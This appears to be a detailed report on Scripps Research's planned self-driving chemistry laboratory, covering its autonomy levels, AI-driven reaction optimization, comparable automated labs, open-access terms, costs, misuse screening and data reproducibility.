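The Chemistry Node could be at either L2 or L3. If a technician has to carry each plate from the Big Kahuna to the chromatograph and start the measurement, the node would probably be at L2, however good its AI is. If the technician only weighs out a user's substrate at the start and keeps the solvent bottles full, it could reach L3.

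In 2024, Hung and colleagues placed most laboratories working on faster discovery between L0 and L2, and a few at L3. Other scales give higher numbers, so a level means little unless its scale is named. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), for example, uses five levels and puts several platforms at the fourth, including A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley.

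The laboratory Scripps Research promises best matches the fourth of five levels in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025). At that level, called "closed-loop bounded autonomy", a system chooses and runs experiments within a safe range that people define, and uses automated measurements as feedback.

### Eight decisions in one campaign

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing the whole system, including what people decide and do, because a platform's label can hide who is responsible. The table applies this approach to a search for better reaction conditions at the Chemistry Node.

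| Decision | Who makes it under the published plan | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user, who submits an idea | Whether the software may suggest a different goal |
| Search space | Probably the user, with help from the team Doyle leads on experimental design | Who has the last word on the list of ingredients |
| Protocol | The node "translates" the idea into an experiment | Whether software or staff will do this |
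| Next run | AI proposes it | Whether a person must approve it |
| Reading ambiguous data | Software analyzes the results, and Doyle directs quality control | When the software must ask a chemist |
| Stopping | Not stated | Whether the user, a fixed limit or the software ends the search |
| Repairing faults | Not stated, though the facility has dedicated staff | Whether anyone is on call at night |
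| Claiming a result | Not stated, but presumably the chemist who publishes it | Who confirms the identity of the product |

The announcement clearly gives only two of these decisions to software, and one of the two is a proposal. Engle hopes the node will "map out a whole optimization workflow", which would give software more of them.

Requiring approval for every plate would slow the node down. Five plates take about 105 hours at the earlier estimate of 21 hours per cycle. If the user takes 12 hours to approve each plate after the first, the campaign takes about 153 hours, almost 50% longer. But a chemist who looks at each plate might notice a mistake that would have wasted the next one.

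### What "agentically analyzing" results would involve

An ordinary script can measure the peak that appears at the time expected for the product. An AI agent would also have to judge whether that peak comes from the product, whether a strange result deserves a second measurement, and when to ask a person.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such an agent at the University of Toronto. The test reaction joined two molecules of p-toluidine to make a dye. The agent proposed a plate with six oxidants in four amounts each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. A researcher then approved the agent's limits, including the goal, the measurement method, the number of injections into the instrument and the wells it could use.

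Within those limits, the agent decided the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and picked wells to measure again. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results without a message from the researcher.

To identify the dye, the agent looked for a signal at the right mass and compared it with the light absorption, the control wells and the isotope pattern. About 1% of carbon atoms are a slightly heavier isotope, so a molecule with 14 carbons should give a second signal, one mass unit higher and roughly 15% as strong as the first. In the weakest wells the ratio didn't match 14 carbons, because an impurity was leaving the column at the same time. The agent reported the amounts of dye in those wells as upper limits.

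It also flagged two wells where the transfer of the sample had probably failed. Missing such a failure could matter a great deal in a closed loop. In the one-result example from the previous section, the model initially predicted a yield of 30%, with an uncertainty of 20 points. If a failed transfer had given a false yield of 0%, the prediction for a very similar combination (*r* = 0.9) would have dropped to 3%, with an uncertainty of about 9 points. If the best yield elsewhere were 40%, the algorithm would be very unlikely to try that combination, even if its true yield were 60%.

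Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a pure sample confirmed it. Potassium permanganate was by far the best oxidant. Two mixtures containing hypochlorite used up nearly all the starting material but gave less than a tenth as much dye, so a program that tracked only the starting material would have selected a poor oxidant.

The agent ranked the oxidants in the same order as a script did, so for a known product its main contribution was catching failures and impurities. The test of its choices was also limited, because the researcher asked it to measure all 28 wells and it chose only their order and the repeats. In a later simulation with the same data, it reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But it was only choosing which finished reactions to measure, while the Chemistry Node's software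 would also have to choose which reactions to run next.

The researcher raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30 partway through the campaign. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change bypassed the approval process. Remote users will often change their plans after the first plate, so the node's interface needs a proper way to make such changes.

### Laboratories that already choose experiments

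In December 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist in *Nature*. Given a plain request, it used the language model GPT-4 to look up procedures, choose ingredients and write code for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully ran two types of palladium coupling. Both types were already well known, and people still moved the plates by hand.

The most relevant recent work on catalysis is *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026), which describes RoboChem-Flex, a robot from the University of Amsterdam. The robot pushes small portions of reaction mixture through tubing, one after another. It costs about $5,000 if the laboratory already has an instrument to analyze the samples. The user chooses the reagents and the range of conditions, and Bayesian optimization software, rather than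 a language model, chooses the experiments.

One test was a light-driven reaction that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a pyrrole, a small ring molecule. After 15 starting experiments spread across the search space, the algorithm needed 13 more to reach a yield of 71% in two minutes. Chemists had previously reported 71% in five hours and 64% in three minutes. When three results in a row were similar, the program began searching more widely in case there were better conditions elsewhere. Another 21 experiments gave no better result. A larger run then gave a 70% yield of purified product, which suggests the small-scale result was real.

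Another test came closer to the Chemistry Node's first problem. It combined a photocatalyst with a scandium catalyst in a reaction that forms a four-membered ring. The software had to improve the yield, the proportion of one mirror image, and the ratio of two other forms of the product together. After about 30 experiments, the yield and the mirror-image purity were both above 99%. In a run 34 times larger, they fell to 80% and 97%. The ratio of the two other forms was slightly worse than in the published method, at 1:1.5 instead of 1:2, but the new conditions used less of the photocatalyst and the expensive ligand.

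People did the analysis for that test on a separate instrument and returned the results to the software. This manual step would probably limit the system to L2 on Hung and colleagues' scale, although the algorithm still chose the experiments. With about $5,000 of parts and someone with time to carry the samples, a college could get much of the benefit of a closed loop this way.

RoboChem-Flex also applied what it learned from one reaction to another. After a full search on one palladium coupling, the software needed only eight experiments on a related coupling, which gave a 90% yield when the team scaled it up.

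NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* describes a larger system, Flex-Cat, which prepares catalysts, runs reactions under pressure, analyzes the products and picks the next experiments. The team applied it to hydroformylation, which adds carbon monoxide and hydrogen to a simple hydrocarbon to make an aldehyde. Propylene gives two aldehydes, one with a straight carbon chain and one with a branched chain, and manufacturers may want either.

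Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands on a rhodium catalyst, first to favor the branched product, then the straight one, and finally to find catalysts that could switch between them when the conditions changed. It found combinations that worked more than 2.5 times as fast and ligands that reversed the preferred product. The team checked the best candidates in a reactor with ten times the volume. People made the valuable decision to pursue the third goal. An algorithm set to maximize one product would not have searched for a catalyst that could make both. NC State also leads SPEED, one of the other nodes, so it is a natural partner for the Scripps Research team to learn from.

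Language models have now directed experiments on a much larger scale, though in biochemistry. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a collaboration between OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures that make protein without living cells, interpreted the results and formed new hypotheses, while Ginkgo's robots did the laboratory work. The cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best, and the amount of protein per liter rose by 27%. If both figures describe the same recipe, the savings came both from the higher yield and from a mixture that cost about 24% less per liter.

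According to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), the system ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months. Two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people still had to supply the right questions and constraints.

Carrying out a language model's plan in the lab can be harder than writing it. R&D World reports on AutoLabs, a set of language-model agents that convert a chemist's request into robot instructions. The researchers tried five experiments, from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates. The instructions for four of them loaded successfully every time, but the robot fully carried out only two. The Chemistry Node should count finished experiments, because valid instructions can still fail in the lab.

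### A-Lab and the risk of reading one's own data

A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix the ingredients, bake them and scan the product with X-rays, and its software uses the results to choose the next recipe. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on where its atoms are, and a program can compare the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target. But different arrangements of atoms can produce very similar patterns. For example, if the target has two metals in separate, regular positions, a disordered version in which the metals share those positions at random may produce mostly the same peaks. That disordered version may be a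 material that chemists already know.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues raised this problem in a 2024 article in *PRX Energy*. They reviewed the reported products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They also argued that automated fitting of such patterns was not yet reliable.

The A-Lab team eventually corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They analyzed the X-ray diffraction patterns of the other 40 by hand and upheld the software's conclusion for 36. X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive for the remaining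 four. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

The critics were largely right about novelty. The two sides still appear to disagree about identification, since the team stands by nine in ten of the results. Although the laboratory was promoted for its speed, people spent far longer than 17 days working out what it had made.

A closed loop makes this kind of mistake worse, because software that records a false success stops searching for a real one. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same warning about single false observations. The risk is greatest when the software checks only whether the data fit the expected answer, so it also needs to check what other answers would fit.

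Organic chemists face a similar problem. The straight and branched aldehydes in the Flex-Cat study have the same mass because they contain the same atoms, so a mass spectrometer that measures only molecular mass can't distinguish them. For a known reaction, chemists can usually identify the product by comparing it with a pure sample. For a new reaction, a chemist would have to purify the product and determine its structure by another method, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, before anyone claimed a discovery.

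The partners could test their software in advance by adding a few wells to ordinary plates, each containing a known wrong product with the same mass as the intended one, and counting how often the software reported a success. This would give users an error rate for the analysis, which yield figures cannot provide.

### Who fixes the robots at night

A-Lab now runs about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out after midnight, the work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

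Even very reliable machines need this kind of help, because a plate involves so many operations. Suppose each of 96 wells needs five operations and one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. The chance of completing all 480 without a fault is 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 62%, so a laboratory that ran one plate a night would have trouble on more than a third of nights. With one fault in 10,000 operations, it would have trouble on about one night in 20. These failure rates are invented, but they show why a laboratory that works well in a demonstration can still need someone to intervene overnight every week.

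Software can deal with some faults. The platform that Canty and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts errors into those it can recover from and those that need a person, and its programs can add steps to get around an obstacle. Other faults are more physical, as when protein came out of solution and partly blocked the tubing in one RoboChem-Flex test.

Remote repair also can't save every experiment. If a robot jams just before it should add acid to stop 96 reactions, the reactions keep going until the student wakes up and fixes it. If that takes an hour, the yields are no longer comparable with those from other plates. The software has to account for the delay, or it will attribute the effect on the yields to the ligands.

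Automation changes people's work but does not always make it more pleasant. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told Michigan Public that she used to rush the design of her experiments to leave time for pipetting, and that she now spends longer on design while the robots work overnight. But Hung and colleagues report that many students may find looking after robots as dull as bench work, or duller. The people who look after the robots may not be the ones who gain time to think.

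Scripps Research has not announced who will be on call for the Chemistry Node. The award can pay for operators, but the institute will have to choose between paying for overnight staff and running long campaigns that may sit idle until morning. That delay may be acceptable to a user with a slow reaction and no deadline.

### Is choosing the experiments enough?

Many of the people who build these laboratories would call them autonomous even when people choose the goal. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) judges autonomy by how much of the research cycle a system can reliably repeat without a step that requires a person. Setting limits at the start, watching the system and keeping an emergency stop don't count against it, but requiring a person's approval in every round does. By this standard, a laboratory is autonomous in the same way as a self-driving car whose passenger picks the destination.

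Others think that choosing the goal is the important part of science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the highest of its six levels for a system that can identify important problems and create new concepts. In Hung and colleagues' survey, only 26% of the experimentalists who answered were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The others wanted to keep tasks such as forming hypotheses or interpreting data for themselves. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it advertised. It measured what researchers wanted in 2023, which is little evidence of what machines can do now.

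The nickel search is the better evidence for this view. Bucci and colleagues raised the yield above 57% by rethinking how their catalyst worked. An algorithm limited to their original list could have met the narrower definition of autonomy without ever exceeding that yield.

But the stricter definition is too narrow. A new graduate student who works on a supervisor's problem still makes many independent decisions, which automated equipment does not. The boundary is also moving, since GPT-5 was already forming hypotheses in the Ginkgo experiments.

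The Chemistry Node needs only the narrower kind of autonomy. Its purpose is to turn other people's ideas into experiments, so the users have to set the goals. If the node chose its own questions, its experiments would take robot time away from users. The partners also call it a "discovery engine", which implies more autonomy, but the chemists who use it can choose the questions.

If a person must approve every plate, the node will be an automated laboratory with software that gives good advice. That could be very useful, but it wouldn't be the closed loop that Orzolek expects by the fourth year. The partners could show whether the loop is closed by publishing, for each campaign, how many rounds ran without anyone approving or changing them and how many times somebody had to step in.

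## Open access: who may use the laboratory, and on what terms

UCLA and Scripps Research call the Chemistry Node an "open-access" laboratory, which could mean that anyone may apply to use it, that every applicant gets in, that use is free, or that the methods and data are public. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. Astronomers from any country can apply for time on the Hubble Space Telescope and observe for free if accepted, but reviewers turn down most proposals. A commercial testing laboratory accepts almost any customer but charges for its services.

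Public data depends on what the node records and releases. The other three meanings of open access concern who gets to use the robots, and NSF's rules are more informative about them than the partners' announcement.

### Who may apply

NSF's call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025), requires the network to be available to researchers in universities and industry, including small companies with federal innovation grants. NSF also wants the nodes to recruit from institutions that seldom own such equipment: R2 universities (which do less research than the top tier), primarily undergraduate institutions, and two-year colleges.

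The call gives seven examples of users a node might serve. Power users would run complex experiments across several nodes, and teachers would use the equipment in their courses. "Prototyping" users would test a procedure remotely before setting it up in their own laboratories. First-time users are welcome, but NSF expects them to have laboratory experience and a significant scientific problem to solve. A student who has never run a reaction would probably have to use the node as part of a class.

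To recruit new users, the node holds a workshop and looks for people with interesting experiments that suit its equipment. It then selects users through a review process that it designs. Those selected must attend a second, on-boarding workshop, where they learn to operate the system. Each node must set aside money for these new users in years 2, 3 and 4, and must also reserve staff and instrument time in the last two years. It may use some of that time for undergraduate or graduate courses.

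Attending two workshops is harder for a professor who teaches several courses a semester and has no research staff than for a research group that can send a postdoc. Online workshops, or travel money from the reserved funds, would help the node reach the colleges it is supposed to recruit.

### "A user anywhere in the world"

Orzolek expects the finished system to take ideas from a user "anywhere in the world", but the same announcement describes the laboratory as "nationally accessible", which fits NSF's program better. In its call, NSF described access "from across the entire United States to support all Americans", and it said when announcing the awards that the network would transform how US researchers conduct experiments. Boston University (2026), which leads a biotechnology node, also promises access to researchers "from anywhere in the country".

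The call excludes companies on two federal lists of firms linked to China's military, but not foreign users as a group. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the listed companies may not take part in any activity of the NSF directorate that runs the network. A listed company could not use the node even through an office in California.

Two American test beds for computer science show how the node might treat everyone else. Chameleon is open to US computer scientists and their international collaborators, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. At FABRIC, a test bed for networking research, project leaders from countries where it has no active collaboration may need a review by NSF. FABRIC does not approve anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions.

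If the Chemistry Node adopted similar rules, a chemist in Brazil or Kenya would find it easiest to get access by working with an American partner. A foreign user with a rare substrate would also have to get it through customs, a practical obstacle that doesn't arise in computing. A user who needed only chemicals the node already stocks would avoid this problem.

Orzolek's phrase is true of the web interface, which anyone could presumably open from anywhere. But it goes further than anything NSF has said if it is read as a promise that anyone will be allowed to use the laboratory.

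### How many users could get in

Applicants for the award had to estimate how many people would use their node and explain how they would divide its time among different groups. Scripps Research has not published its answers or announced any quotas.

The division matters because it limits how many newcomers the node can serve. As a rough calculation, at the earlier estimate of 21 hours per cycle, a robot that handled one plate at a time without stopping would finish about 417 plates a year. If it works 70% of the time and spends half of that time on the test bed, that leaves 146 plates, or 29 searches of five plates each. If a fifth of those searches went to newcomers from the recruitment workshops, the node could serve about six newcomers a year, or about 23 with four plates running at once.

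The percentages are invented, because the call requires only that a node reserve "a percentage" of its resources. But even 23 newcomers a year would be few for a country with hundreds of colleges that teach chemistry. The laboratory could take more if their searches were smaller. A search of 50 reactions needs only about half a plate, so staff could put two users' reactions on the same plate if both needed the same temperature and reaction time.

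The node will therefore have to turn people away or make them wait if it is at all popular. The criteria for choosing among requests could easily work against small colleges. NSF wants the workshops to identify "interesting and impactful experiments". A panel that ranked requests by expected impact would tend to favor chemists with preliminary results and long publication lists, who are more likely to have good equipment already. Scripps Research could avoid this by ranking requests from small colleges separately and reserving a fixed share of robot time for them.

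Members of Engle's laboratory will use the facility before any of these new users. This is a sensible way to find faults, because they work nearby and can inspect a jammed robot, and a failed plate will not waste an outside user's only sample.

### What use will cost, and who owns the results

The call neither requires nor forbids user fees. NSF's money can cover the running costs during the award, so the node could be free for academic users. The partners have not announced whether it will be.

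Companies may pay a different price. Under a federal equipment regulation cited in the call, award recipients should consider charging user fees where appropriate. They generally may not use equipment bought with a federal award to undercut private companies that offer equivalent services. That rule would cover any new instrument the node bought with this award, but it may not cover the Big Kahuna, which was probably there already.

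The best public indication of what remote access costs comes from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which runs its own remote laboratory. On a page for donors, the university asks for $100,000 to fund either two semesters of classes or five student capstone projects ($20,000 per project), and at least $250,000 to fund one faculty member's research for two years.

These are fundraising targets, so they may include more than laboratory time. Carnegie Mellon's laboratory also offers far more techniques than the Chemistry Node is likely to. Still, at $125,000 a year each, the node's annual budget of nearly $4.9 million would support only 39 faculty members. After the award ends, a professor with a large federal grant might be able to pay $20,000 for one project, but few teachers at two-year colleges could.

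Even when the service is free, the user has to buy or make the substrate, pack it safely and mail it. She may also have to supply the pure product needed for calibration, unless the node's staff make or buy it.

The partners also have not published terms for who owns the results. Suppose a professor asks for better reaction conditions, the Sunthetics software proposes an unusual ligand, and a staff chemist changes the order of addition to make it work. If the resulting process is worth patenting, the professor's college and Scripps Research could both have a claim. US patent law does not recognize software as an inventor, but Sunthetics could still secure some rights through the terms users accept when they log in.

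A written agreement, signed before the first plate is run, would settle most of this and could also set different terms for different users. Chameleon expects its users to publish their research in a widely available journal or conference, and the node could similarly offer academics free use in return for publication. A company that wanted to keep its results private could pay the full cost.

### Emerald Cloud Lab

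Chemists and biologists have been able to rent remote laboratories for years, so there is some evidence of who wants them. An early provider was Emerald Cloud Lab, a company founded by two Carnegie Mellon graduates, with a laboratory in South San Francisco. Arias and Taylor describe in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* how their group at Carnegie Mellon used it to make and test tiny structures of folded DNA.

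The user writes an experiment as a series of commands, like a computer program. Emerald's software checks the commands, puts the experiment in a queue and translates it into instructions for robots and technicians. The technicians handle the steps between machines and the jobs that no robot exists to do, so the laboratory can offer more techniques than a fully automated one could.

The group saw advantages in handing over time-consuming preparation and in letting another laboratory repeat an experiment by running the same code. But software faults and mishandling by technicians also destroyed valuable samples. Often neither the researchers nor Emerald's staff could work out what had gone wrong, so the researchers had to repeat the experiment, far more often than they would have at their own bench, in the hope of finding the cause.

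The equipment was also less flexible than they had assumed. They wanted to use their own buffer, a salt solution that controls acidity, in a routine technique for separating DNA by size, but the instrument couldn't accept it. Emerald changed some functions for them, but they expect larger requests to be less likely to succeed. Some procedures had only one suitable instrument, which limited how many experiments could run at once.

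Arias and Taylor report substantial adoption by drug companies but doubt that the model suits most academic work. Many academic projects are small or use instruments in unusual ways, so they gain little from running hundreds of samples in parallel. The Chemistry Node has an advantage because it concentrates on one kind of experiment that does benefit from parallel runs. Its users will still need a quick way to tell whether the chemistry or the machine caused a low yield, especially if they have mailed in all their substrate.

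### Lilly and Strateos in San Diego

The closest precedent in both subject and location is the Lilly Life Sciences Studio in San Diego, the city that includes La Jolla. Eli Lilly (2020) and the company Strateos unveiled it on 9 January 2020 and described it as the first cloud laboratory to combine automated chemistry and biology in a closed loop. It had more than 100 instruments in 11,500 square feet and storage for over 5 million compounds, according to BioPharma Dive. Lilly designed it as part of a $90 million investment in San Diego, which also paid for the research center around it. Strateos ran the laboratory and promised access to outside researchers and young companies.

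In April 2023, Strateos shifted its focus to designing automated laboratories for its customers' own premises, which it said was what drug companies wanted. It had just completed multimillion-dollar design work for two of the 20 largest.

Lilly sold the San Diego laboratory in September 2024, less than five years after it opened. Arctoris, a contract research company, bought the biology equipment, and SpiroChem bought the chemistry platform. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris* reports that Arctoris moved the automation platform to Oxford.

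Arctoris bought its share of the laboratory to expand its capacity, so it evidently expected enough work to keep the machines busy. But Arctoris sells experiments and data to clients, who don't need to control the robots. The large companies that Strateos courted did want to control robots remotely, but in their own buildings. Without figures for outside use, it is hard to tell whether too few startups used the laboratory or Lilly's priorities changed.

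The lesson for the Chemistry Node concerns users who can't afford their own automated laboratory but want more control than a contract company gives them. Colleges fit that description well, but they have little money, so a service for them will probably need a subsidy for as long as it runs.

The sale also shows that users can lose access to a laboratory even when its equipment survives. A college that had built a course around the San Diego robots would have had to rewrite the course.

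### The university laboratories

Carnegie Mellon opened the first academic cloud laboratory in spring 2024, in partnership with Emerald. The Wall Street Journal reported plans for about 200 types of robotic machine in some 20,000 square feet, modeled on the laboratory in South San Francisco. Users can leave samples at drop points around campus or mail them in, according to Tradeline. A small team of technicians oversees the machines, which run on Emerald's proprietary software.

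Carnegie Mellon University planned to admit students and researchers from high schools, other universities, industry and nonprofits. Anyone may join its online discussions and use its public protocols, but it requires people to complete training before they run experiments. NSF asks something similar of the nodes.

The partnership leaves the university dependent on one company's software. If Emerald changed its strategy as Strateos did, Carnegie Mellon might have to rebuild much of its system. The Chemistry Node could face a similar problem with the web interface Sunthetics will develop. NSF reduces the risk by requiring every node to make its instruments available through open, standardized interfaces, so other software could in principle take over.

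Boston University's DAMP Lab is older, founded in 2018. During the pandemic it was the university's main diagnostic facility and ran 6,000 COVID tests a day. It then returned to research, and in July 2026 it won its own $20 million from NSF. The university attributes this to its years of investment.

A laboratory seems more likely to last if its owner needs it even when outside demand is low. Scripps Research has many chemists who could use the node, so it has a good reason to keep it running after the grant ends. But those chemists will compete with outsiders for time on it. If the institute pays most of the bills, its own researchers will have a strong case for going first.

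At a workshop at Carnegie Mellon, James Barr von Oehsen, who directs the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, advised finding out what campuses' existing experimental laboratories contain before building a national network. The recruitment workshops will come too late for that, since NSF has already chosen the 20 nodes. They could still show which services nearby universities already offer, so that the node doesn't spend its limited time duplicating them.

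### A robot on campus instead

The alternative is to put a cheap robot in each college. RoboChem-Flex, the Amsterdam machine, costs about $5,000 for a laboratory that already has a suitable analytical instrument, so NSF could have bought the parts for about 3,900 of these machines with $19.5 million.

That comparison understates the cost of the small robot, because parts are only a fraction of it. Somebody has to build the robot, keep it working and teach others to use it, and a two-year college may not have the analytical instrument. Setting up and integrating a laboratory's hardware also takes time, usually weeks or months according to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026). The AI company is developing a common specification that lets AI agents operate any device with a programmable interface, and says it cuts this work to hours or minutes. Outside laboratories were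 only beginning to try it in August 2026, but even a much smaller time saving would matter to a college without an automation engineer.

Local machines also avoid some of the problems that Arias and Taylor had with Emerald. A chemist beside the machine can watch a liquid turn cloudy, replace a blocked tube or try a buffer that nobody anticipated. Arias and Taylor suggest that simple liquid-handling robots or small self-driving systems may be just as useful to groups that don't need to run many samples in parallel.

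The central laboratory is better when an experiment needs a large collection of catalysts or high-pressure equipment. No college would stock dozens of expensive ligands for one search, but the laboratory can spread the cost over many users. It can also employ a specialist who has seen the same fault many times.

Chemists have not settled on how to manage equitable access, or on whether local and regional facilities matter more than national ones. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *2024 Aut Awardees* (2024) reports on a meeting where they discussed both questions. Local and national facilities could work together. For example, a college could use the Chemistry Node to find out which ligands are worth buying, then do the detailed work on its own small robot. NSF's category of prototyping users allows for something close to this.

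### What students learn from a distance

The announcement promises "hands-on learning" for students from other institutions. Students who submit a plate through a website don't handle anything in the laboratory, so either they will need to visit La Jolla or the announcement is using "hands-on" loosely.

Arias and Taylor have mixed views on how well remote work trains students. A beginner can use the basic tools without writing code, and one set of commands gives access to many techniques that would each take months to master at the bench. Students also gain time to plan experiments and analyze data.

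But the software did not teach good laboratory practice or check for it. Experienced chemists notice small things, such as a powder that hasn't dissolved or a droplet stuck to the side of a tube, and remember them when a result looks odd. A remote user sees none of this unless someone has programmed the machine to record it. The two researchers found that people needed bench experience to write sensible procedures and guess what had gone wrong. They warn that a mature cloud laboratory could displace the bench experience that students need.

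This is one research group's account, and the group did not compare the skills of students trained in different ways, but it is still a good reason to doubt that remote work can replace a first laboratory course. A student who has never weighed a powder that clings to the spatula will struggle to see why a robot might deliver the wrong dose.

Remote use makes more sense as a second step. A class could run four reactions by hand, predict which change in conditions would help most, and send the node a plate to test the prediction. The students would compare how much their own yields varied between repeats with how much the robot's did. They would also have 96 results to work with, which a class rarely has time to produce.

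Engle wants the node to produce chemists who know catalysis, AI and automation. His own students can probably learn all three, since they will work near the robots and talk to the people who repair them. Students elsewhere would get a narrower education unless the node gave them some of the same contact, for example by offering summer placements or showing them its failed runs as well as its successes. Testing whether students can diagnose a bad plate would measure their learning better than counting how many people logged in.

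### Why an open laboratory needs limits

A laboratory that accepted every request would be dangerous. Some users would ask for mixtures that overheat or give off toxic gas, usually by mistake. Someone might also try to use the robots to develop a chemical to harm people.

Small reactions make accidents less serious, because a few milligrams can release only a little heat or gas. They offer less protection against misuse, because the node's main product is information about how to make molecules, and a harmful recipe could do more harm than the tiny amount of material produced.

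Remote access weakens some ordinary safeguards. In a university laboratory, colleagues and supervisors see what a chemist is working on and can ask why. The node instead receives a request, and perhaps a vial of powder, from a stranger. The easier the system is to use, the less chemistry users have to know, so they are less likely to recognize a hazard in their own requests.

NSF requires all nodes to prevent inappropriate use, with procedures for secure access and for monitoring users' activity. Applicants had to describe how they would vet users and experiments. NSF also expects the nodes to run pilot projects that assess their safety and security. The call for proposals is more specific about biology, requiring measures that follow federal policy on research that could be misused or could make pathogens more dangerous. It cites no equivalent policy for chemicals, so within existing chemical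 law, Scripps Research has to work out more of its own rules than a biotechnology node does.

The main international law is the Chemical Weapons Convention, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty lists certain chemicals for special controls, but its ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. It allows peaceful work with toxic chemicals, including medical research. A node that followed the same principle would consider a request's purpose as well as the chemicals it involves.

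The OPCW has treated AI as both a new risk and a possible aid to its own work, and its scientific advisers set up a temporary working group on the subject in 2025. The organization works through its member governments and doesn't approve individual experiments, so the node's staff will make those decisions day to day.

Those decisions have three parts. The first is to confirm who the user is, where she works and why she wants the experiment. For the second, a chemist can compare the requested ingredients and likely products with lists of controlled substances and look closely at anything unfamiliar. Staff can also test a mailed sample to check that it matches its label. The third is to check whether the reaction's temperature, pressure and scale are safe for this equipment.

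In a closed loop, the software chooses later experiments, so checking the original request isn't enough. But a fixed search space makes the checking manageable. The earlier nickel example has 13,824 combinations, but only 424 different pairs of its ingredients can end up in the same vial. A chemist, helped by software, could check those pairs once for dangerous reactions, then examine the substrates, the temperatures and any risky combinations of three or more ingredients. The loop could then run freely within the approved list, much as Minerva does with its built-in exclusions. Any new ingredient that the user or the software proposed would need the same review.

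Searches for unexpected products are harder to screen because nobody can check all the possible products in advance. The node could limit these searches to ingredients its chemists know well, keep the amounts small, and have a person look at any unfamiliar product before the system makes more of it or releases the procedure.

Other developers are also building checks into their systems. Boston University wants its software to turn a plain request into an experiment that meets safety guidelines before the user can click to run it, although automated checks can miss things too. Anthropic is sharing its hardware specification with a first group of partners to develop safety tests and good practices, and plans to make it open source only afterward.

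The Chemistry Node will probably receive few enough requests for people to read them all. If it received 200 a year and a chemist spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. Difficult cases would take longer, but the cost would still be small compared with an annual budget of nearly $4.9 million. The reviews would also catch many honest mistakes before they wasted a plate.

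Vetting can also exclude people unfairly. A teacher at a small college or the founder of a new company may be harder to identify than a chemist at a famous university, and may have no safety office to vouch for them. Scripps Research could reduce this risk by publishing what evidence it accepts, who makes the decision and how a rejected applicant can appeal, which it could do without revealing the details of its screening.

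## Reproducible and shared data: what must be recorded

The Chemistry Node can serve only a few chemists directly. Everyone else will benefit only if they can use its results. Orzolek hopes the data will improve the understanding of "reproducible and transferable chemistry".

A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again with the same equipment. It is reproducible if another laboratory gets it by following the written record. A method is transferable if it also works on other substrates or at other scales.

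A reaction can be repeatable in one laboratory without being reproducible in another. In 2003, Nicholas Leadbeater and Maria Marco reported that a Suzuki coupling, which normally needs palladium, seemed to work without a metal catalyst. Two years later, Leadbeater's group traced the effect to about 50 parts per billion of palladium in its commercial sodium carbonate. A laboratory with a purer batch could have followed the published procedure exactly and got almost no product. A robot would not have exposed the problem, because it would have dosed the contaminated salt accurately every time. A record of the salt's supplier and batch would at least have given chemists who couldn't reproduce the result somewhere to start looking.

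### Why published reactions make poor training data

Chemists have published millions of reactions, but models trained on them often predict yields poorly. One reason is that few chemists publish their failures. Fitzner and colleagues studied more than 62,000 Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which use palladium to join nitrogen to a flat ring of carbon atoms. In *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?*, they found that the reported yields were skewed toward high values. By contrast, when Doyle's group and Merck tested thousands of combinations for one such coupling, about 30% gave no product.

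Even a recorded failure can be hard to interpret. Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues (2023), in *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, describe a proposal to sort failures into three kinds: the starting material disappeared without giving the product, most of it remained, or the experiment did not go as planned. A model should learn different things from the first two and probably nothing about chemistry from the third. A yield of zero under one set of conditions also does not show that the reaction would fail under others, so *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of reaction feasibility, does not treat a zero-yield record as proof that a reaction is impossible.

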